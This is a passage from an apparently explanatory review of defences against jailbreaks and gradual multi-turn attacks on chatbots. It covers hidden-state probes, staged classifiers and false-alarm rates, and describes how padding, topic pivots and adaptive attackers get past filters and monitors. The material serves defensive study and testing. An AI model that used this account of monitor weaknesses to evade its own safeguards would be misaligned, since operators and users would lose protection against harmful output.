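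The filter also lowered attacks' average success rate against newer models, from 34% to 10% for GPT-5 and from 39% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while refusals on XSTest roughly doubled, to 12.2% and 7.4%. When the researchers left two attack methods out of the filter's training data, those methods' success rates against Llama 3 8B still fell from about 41% to 16%.

Another test used a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, these exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-turn attacks do not. The filter reduced their success rate against GPT-4o from 77% to 20%. But the test merged each conversation into a single prompt, so it provides little evidence about how well the filter follows a person from turn to turn.

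In the independent tests by Miah and colleagues described earlier, which used the released version with η at zero, the filter reduced the average success rate of attacks by only about a third. The developers' own results for Llama 3 8B at that setting show only a slightly larger reduction, from 43% to 26%. The larger reductions depend mainly on the stricter setting, which interferes more with ordinary questions.

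*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies learned barriers to the model's internal signals instead of sentence embeddings. When a signal approaches the unsafe region, the system changes that signal while the model is running, so the system doesn't have to block the message. Replacing the neural barriers with linear ones, which can only draw a straight boundary, more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

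### Reading the model's signals before it answers

The probes described earlier read a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Liu, He and colleagues built a similar detector, called Sentinel, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. Sentinel reads the hidden states of the prompt's last token just before the model starts to answer.

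Sentinel first trains a small probe for each layer and keeps the layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts well. It then discards layers that respond to altered prompts in nearly the same way as a layer already chosen. The hidden states of the remaining five to eight layers together feed a final classifier. Sentinel adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt.

The researchers trained Sentinel on 1,000 sexually explicit texts and 1,000 descriptions of pleasant scenes at home, with no conversations. It still classified a mixture of harmless conversations and multi-turn attacks with 97.0% accuracy. This suggests that some of the signal carries over to conversations, but accuracy alone doesn't show the false-positive rate. The harmless conversations and the attacks also came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to separate.

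Results on another test set show why the false-positive rate matters. On its 5,350 short texts, some harmful and some harmless, Sentinel's accuracy was about 84% for all six models tested. The reported precision and recall imply that Sentinel flagged more than 90% of the harmless texts. They also imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have given the same accuracy. When the researchers adjusted the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless texts, Sentinel detected between 5% and 26% of the harmful ones. Some of the texts, including tweets, are unlike the training data, but much of what people send to a chatbot is also unlike it.

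Liu, He and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could calculate how each change to a prompt would affect it. This attacker always defeated a version that used one layer, but succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full version, which used several, because changes that lowered the score in one layer tended to raise it in another. That is an improvement, but 58% is still too high to be safe. The attacker consistently failed when the altered prompt also had to keep its hidden states close to those of a request the model had refused, but a real attacker has no reason to accept that restriction.

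### Reading the signals while the model answers

A disguised request may look harmless until the model begins to carry it out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that hidden states at the end of a jailbreak prompt often resemble those of harmless prompts, then move toward those of harmful ones as the model writes. Their detector follows this movement during the answer:

1. Before deployment, it records hidden states from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions at eight layers. For each group it calculates a centre and how widely the states vary around it.
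2. For every token the model writes, it subtracts the distance to the harmful centre from the distance to the harmless one. A high result means that the answer is moving toward the harmful group.
3. It averages these results over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and over the eight layers. The outcome goes into a weighted average that forgets old values, like the one described above for messages.
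4. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the detector pauses the answer and asks a language model to judge the prompt and the text so far.
5. If the judge considers them unsafe, the answer ends there. Otherwise the detector resets its average, and the model continues writing.

As in the chemistry student's case, the reset stops a topic that the judge has already cleared from repeatedly triggering alarms.

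The researchers tested twelve attacks on four open models. The table gives the average success rates.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard, reading the prompt | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard did better than the guard model on three of the four, but the comparison favours TrajGuard because its judge was given part of the answer as well as the prompt, while the guard was given only the prompt. One of the twelve attacks extended over several turns. Its success rate fell from 68–85%, depending on the model, to 5–14%.

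For most attacks, the alarm came 18 to 33 tokens into the answer, or after a sentence or two. The attack that took longest to detect averaged about 86 tokens. If the first harmful answer triggers the alarm, the delay is zero messages, but a product that displays text as the model writes would already have shown the start of that answer. Holding back the first hundred tokens or so would usually prevent this, but users would wait longer for text to appear.

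TrajGuard flagged none of 200 ordinary instructions. Vicuna alone refused 37% of sensitive but harmless prompts, and TrajGuard raised that by 1.5 percentage points. The low false-positive rate was mostly due to the judge. When the researchers removed it and relied on the hidden states alone, the rate rose by 18.4 percentage points. When they instead removed the hidden-state monitor and had the judge check the answer every 40 tokens, the false-positive rate was the same as for the full system, but the added time per answer rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. In that test, the monitor therefore mainly saved computation by determining when to call the judge.

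### Access and long inputs

Sentinel and TrajGuard need the model's hidden states, so a company that rents a closed model would normally have to use a separate classifier or something like the neural barrier function. The reference data are also specific to one model, so an operator who changes models has to record new hidden states and retrain or recalibrate the detector. Liu, Liu and colleagues add that specialised fields such as medicine and law may need their own calibration.

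The main experiments in both studies did not test long or padded inputs, so there is little evidence on how either detector handles them. Sentinel avoids the worst dilution by using the last token. When the researchers instead averaged the hidden states of all the tokens, accuracy on one test set fell by about 60 percentage points, to 33%. But the last token may retain little of a request made thousands of tokens earlier. Reading the hidden states at regular intervals, which helped kNNGuard on long inputs, might also help Sentinel.

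TrajGuard has a better chance against padding because it reads the answer. Filler can hide a request from a filter, but if the model complies, the harmful text still appears in its answer. However, TrajGuard's reference states come from instructions alone, and hidden states from long inputs may differ from them, as they did for kNNGuard. An answer written after a hundred pages of filler might therefore seem unusual for reasons unrelated to harm, or be too unlike the harmful examples to trigger the judge.

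## False alarms, combined checks and the response to a flag

Very few of the people who talk to a chatbot are attacking it, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Take Zscaler's conversation classifier, for which Hu and colleagues report a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%, and suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. A million conversations would give these results:

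| | Attacks | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 921 | 27,972 |
| Passed | 79 | 971,028 |

Of the 28,893 flagged conversations, 921 would be attacks, a precision of about 3%. The same detector had a higher precision on Zscaler's benchmark, 95.9%, because 42% of the conversations there were attacks.

If π is the share of conversations that are attacks, then

precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

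| Share of attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 42% | 95.9% |
| 10% | 78.5% |
| 1% | 24.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict harmful behaviour by models, corrects for it by recalculating precision at a harmful share of 8%, an estimate based on the rate of malicious user queries. At that share, Zscaler's precision would be 74%. The share is probably far lower for the most serious subjects. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic in a month-long trial. If they caught at least half of the attacks, attacks made up at most 0.1% of traffic.

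*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a detector that matches messages against fixed patterns and adds up the scores over a conversation. It caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, so 81.5% of its flags were correct. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, that figure would fall to 7%. At the same attack rate, Zscaler would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2.8% to about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct.

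The ratio of recall to the false-positive rate is a more stable measure. Zscaler's ratio is about 33, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by that much, whatever they were before. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect fabricated citations, notes that the share of fabricated citations affects a benchmark's precision figures but not its ranking of the tools. One of the better tools had a precision of only 4% when 2% of citations were fabricated. The ranking can still change if ordinary cases are easier or harder to judge than those in the benchmark.

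With a precision of 3%, 97 of every 100 people flagged are innocent, so a flag alone is not enough evidence to suspend an account or report a user. Reviewing every flag by hand is also impractical, because 28,893 flags at five minutes each would take about 2,400 hours.

Refusing is harder to rule out. By the earlier comparison of harm and benefit, refusing a flagged request makes sense if helping an attacker would do more than about 30 times as much harm as helping a harmless user would do good. That may well be true of a request for a working method for a weapon, but not of a request for a rude letter. The flag is most useful for deciding which requests to examine next, since flagged requests make up less than 3% of the traffic but include 92% of the attacks.

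### What each response costs a harmless user

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Loses the answer, often without knowing what to change | Most refusals are mistaken when attacks are rare |
| Ask what the user needs | Has to write another message | An attacker can lie |
| Remove the bulk and judge again | Waits slightly longer | Does little about a pivot |
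| Answer with more care | May lose a detail that matters | Safe-looking answers can add up to something harmful |
| Send to a stronger check | Waits slightly longer | Costs computation and may repeat the first check's errors |
| Hold for human review | Waits for hours, and a stranger reads the conversation | Reviewers can handle only a small share of flags |

Asking the user a question takes them little effort and often improves the answer, as Zheng and colleagues found when users explained themselves. But it can also feel like an accusation, so it is better to ask about the task ("Is this for a school lesson?") than about the user's motives. Removing the padding has almost no effect on honest users as long as only the guard receives the shortened text.

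A careful answer leaves out the dangerous part and helps with the rest. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI says the improvement extends to severe cases where the risk comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request, which would include many conversations that turn harmful. OpenAI is describing its own product, but its account suggests that a model can refuse less often without becoming less safe.

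Anthropic often passes a flagged request to a less capable model. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5 may go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Switching models reduces the harm a missed attack can do and still gives a harmless user an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

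The arrangement has other drawbacks. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same request may then trigger the classifier again because it is still in the history. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so the trigger may be something the user never typed. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges only in the categories where it reports the fewest false positives. Organisations that do legitimate security or biology work can apply for verified access with fewer restrictions, similar to the arrangement suggested earlier for authorised testers.

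Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag a margin of probably harmless requests, because a narrow jailbreak may then expose only that margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. A newer classifier blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding.

The margin was even wider in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked, although Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell how much the change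 weakened protection, if at all.

An operator also has to decide whether to tell the user about a flag. The programmer Simon Willison reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had abandoned hidden safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic's developers explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. They still called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". A harmless user who doesn't know about a flag can't correct it, and may trust an answer that a safeguard has made worse.

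### Combining evidence of bulk and pivots

Bulk is weak evidence of harm because many ordinary inputs are long or repetitive. Suppose a filter for bulk flags 30% of attacks and 5% of harmless conversations. An attack is then six times as likely to be flagged as a harmless conversation, so a flag raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to only 0.6%. A pivot is stronger evidence, and with Zscaler's figures, a flag from the pivot detector raises the probability from 0.1% to 3.2%.

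If the two detectors make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply, so both flags together would multiply the odds of an attack by 197 and raise its probability to about 16%. But the same harmless conversation can trigger both detectors. For example, when an engineer pastes in a long server log and then asks how an intruder got in, the log triggers the bulk filter and the question may trigger the pivot detector. If many harmless users do something similar, the pivot detector might flag 10% of harmless conversations that contain bulk, instead of 2.8%, and the probability of an attack after both flags would be only about 5%.

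Requiring both signals would miss a stuffed request sent as the first message, as well as any pivot in a short conversation. Acting on either signal would catch more attacks but could flag up to 7.8% of harmless conversations. It makes more sense to use the signals for different decisions, because they also differ in cost. A compression program can measure repetition in a single pass, whereas detecting a pivot normally takes a model that reads the conversation. (Irrelevant bulk is the exception, because a filter has to find the request first.)

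A two-stage check could work as follows:

1. For every message, the filter measures length and repetition, and a probe or small classifier updates the conversation's risk score.
2. If the message is unusually long or repetitive, the filter removes exact duplicates and scans the segments. The bulk itself does not raise the risk score.
3. If the risk score passes a low threshold, a stronger classifier reads the conversation together with the answer that the model is writing.
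4. The system withholds the answer, or the dangerous part of it, only if the combined evidence passes a much higher threshold.

The first threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little computation and usually goes unnoticed, but the second has to be strict because users will notice its errors.

### Why two checks are not twice as good

Suppose the first check is Zscaler's detector and the second has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% when tested alone on all traffic. The table shows the results for the same million conversations when the system acts only on those that both checks flag.

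| Second check | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 921 | 27,972 | 3.2% |
| Errors independent of the first check's | 829 | 559 | 60% |
| Repeats 20% of the first check's false alarms | 829 | 5,594 | 13% |
| All its false alarms are also the first check's | 829 | 19,980 | 4% |

With independent errors, the second check clears 98% of the false alarms. In the last row, it has the same recall and overall false-positive rate but clears less than a third of them. The number of harmless people affected differs by a factor of 36, yet an operator who tested each check separately could not tell the two cases apart. To do so, the operator would have to run the second check on conversations that the first has flagged.

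Overlapping misses have the opposite effect. If the second check's 100 misses include all 79 attacks that the first missed, the pair catches 900 attacks instead of 829. In a system that acts when *either* check raises a flag, overlapping false alarms do less harm, but attacks that both checks miss go undetected.

A second check that reads only flagged conversations also can't catch what the first one missed. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, reports results that appear to exceed this limit. With a threshold of 0.3, its fast classifier caught 88.9% of disguised harmful requests. Sending inputs that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a slower classifier, 34% of the total, reportedly raised recall to 94.4%. But if inputs below 0.3 pass without further checks, recall can't exceed 88.9%, so either the two figures come from different settings or one of them is wrong.

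Adding more stages increases this loss. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) calculates that ten classifiers in a row, each with 95% recall, would together keep only about 60% of the cases they should find, if their errors are independent.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured a similar loss in network intrusion detection. Adding a language model as the final check reduced false alarms, but recall fell from 0.53 to between 0.30 and 0.41. A redesigned system gave the model fewer false alarms to review and more evidence about each attack. In three simulated networks, Gemini 4 then removed 56 to 75% of the remaining false alarms without discarding any attack found by the earlier stages. The quality of the evidence passed to the final check may matter as much as the choice of model.

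Layers can also contribute very unequally. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for government chatbots, found that 43.6% of its attack scenarios were caught by one layer and no other. For each of the other three layers in the comparison, that share was between 0.1% and 1.1%. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from one layer, although the paper interprets the results as evidence that the layers complement each other.

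Checks that rely on different information should share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the main model's internal signals, with two external classifiers, which read the text. The two classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less computation.

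### Staged classifiers in use

Anthropic's production system puts this finding to use. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judges each answer in context. The final score combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores can be any positive or negative number, and higher scores indicate more risk. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. In a million exchanges, the system would send about 55,000 to the second stage and refuse 500, so the second stage clears about 99% of what it receives.

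Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They report costs relative to the oldest version and count a method as a serious vulnerability if it extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
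| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computation as running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

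The size of the reduction in refusals depends on which earlier figure is used. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% reduction, from the 0.38% published for the original system to 0.05%. In the table, however, the older system refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the reduction about a third. Both intermediate versions also refused less often than the final one. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so the remaining errors may mainly affect scientists.

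The vulnerability rates are encouraging but are based on very few discoveries. Testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the final system and five in 569,000 against the previous version. Expert testers outside the main programme also found methods that worked across many questions against the previous version, though only with automated tools and substantial effort. The tests covered weapons, so they provide little evidence about conversations that turn to fraud or harassment.

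Google DeepMind uses a different rule for calling the second stage. In the system that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe classifies the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and sends only the uncertain ones to Gemini. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these estimates is wide. Unlike a system that escalates everything suspicious, this one refuses a request on the probe's score alone when that score is high enough, so Gemini never reviews the probe's confident mistakes.

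OpenAI's version, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, first checks only whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology. If it does, the system runs a second classifier that uses more compute. This should catch a gradual pivot to harm within the subject, because the first stage doesn't need to detect the pivot. The drawback is that biology students' conversations about their subject all go through the second check too.

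### Filters tested on matched prompts

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters together with the models they protect, whereas most earlier jailbreak studies had measured only whether an attack defeated the model. Each of its 417 harmful prompts is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, so a filter can't succeed just by recognising the topic. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial is paired with one about the history of bomb technology.

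The first three columns of the table give their results for prompts without a jailbreak. The time taken comes from a separate test on multi-turn attacks. The last column shows precision recalculated for traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Seconds per case | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 | 1.5% |
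| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.1% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 | 0.8% |
| OpenAI o3, as a judge | 99% | 14% | 7.22 | 0.7% |

The false-positive rates come entirely from hard negatives, so precision in ordinary traffic should be higher than in the last column. The table still shows why the highest recall doesn't make the best first check. o3 catches slightly more than Llama Guard, but it flags more than twice as many harmless prompts and takes far longer. It would be more suitable as a second check. (The paper's text gives the times in milliseconds, but the seconds in its table are much more plausible for a reasoning model.)

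Xin and colleagues' main finding is that nearly every jailbreak they tested could be detected by at least one filter, which suggests that earlier studies overstated the practical danger. Detection by "at least one" filter is a weak standard, because Prompt Guard also flagged every harmless prompt. The o3 results are better evidence, because o3 usually let through less than 5% of the attacks.

They also found that attacks which evade the filters tend to lose some of their effect. Cunningham and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in two disguises of the kind that had evaded older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A disguise that confuses the filter often confuses the model too, which makes its answer less useful. One exception was a method in Xin and colleagues' study that succeeded against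 GPT-4 Turbo in 90% of cases. About a third of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter, although none passed o3.

The GPT-4o test only weakly supports Xin and colleagues' conclusion that filters can catch a gradual multi-turn attack because its final answer is still recognisably harmful. Llama Guard detected the attack mostly from the inputs, flagging 95% of them but only 11% of the answers, although the attack succeeded in 43% of cases. If these rates cover the same conversations, Llama Guard flagged at most about a quarter of the harmful answers.

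All of these attacks were designed to defeat a model, not a filter. In one small test by Xin and colleagues, the attacker took the filter's verdicts into account, and the success rate against a model protected by OpenAI's moderation filter rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter. The adaptive attacker needed about 70% more rounds on average, so the filter slowed the attacks but prevented few of them. More generally, evaluations have found that defences that stop existing attacks work much less well against attacks designed to get around them, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly change this.

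### What a fair test would contain

A fair test would start with a large sample of ordinary traffic. Showing that a false-positive rate is probably below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless conversations with no flags. Some existing tests are far too small for that, including the one by Xin and colleagues, which had 417 harmless prompts. A fair test should also report recall and the false-positive rate separately, so that each operator can calculate precision for the share of attacks in its own traffic.

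Harmless examples also need to vary in ways that affect these defences. Kramár and colleagues report false-positive rates that differ greatly between several kinds of input. The last column gives the rates for an experimental probe that scores an input by its most suspicious tokens.

| Harmless input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Probe using the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and ordinary | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
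| Short hard negatives | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Very long and ordinary | 0.7% | 1.2% | 82.1% |

The probe in the last column would flag four in five users whose coding requests are surrounded by large amounts of code, even though it looks reasonable on short inputs alone. A test of a stuffing defence should therefore include long harmless inputs such as logs, contracts, translation files and retrieved documents. A test of a pivot detector needs conversations that change subject or become more sensitive without becoming harmful, like those of the chemistry student and the worried parent.

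Attacks and harmless examples should have similar lengths and topics, since a detector could otherwise tell them apart by length or topic alone. The operator should report recall for each kind of attack, because a good average can hide a complete failure on gradual escalation or on requests to rework earlier material. The operator should also choose thresholds on one set of examples and measure performance on another. Kramár and colleagues went further and took their ordinary training requests and test requests from different Google products, which is closer to using a detector with new users.

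The test also has to cover the whole system, including its response to a flag. It should measure how much harmful help attackers received before the system acted. It should also measure whether harmless users eventually got a useful answer, how long they waited and how often the same person was flagged again. A detector with a 2% false-positive rate that sends people to a quick second check may do less damage than one with a 0.5% rate that ends the conversation.

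Some testers should know how the defence works and have time to adapt to it. The report should state how many attempts they made, what feedback they received and whether they attacked the complete system or only one stage.
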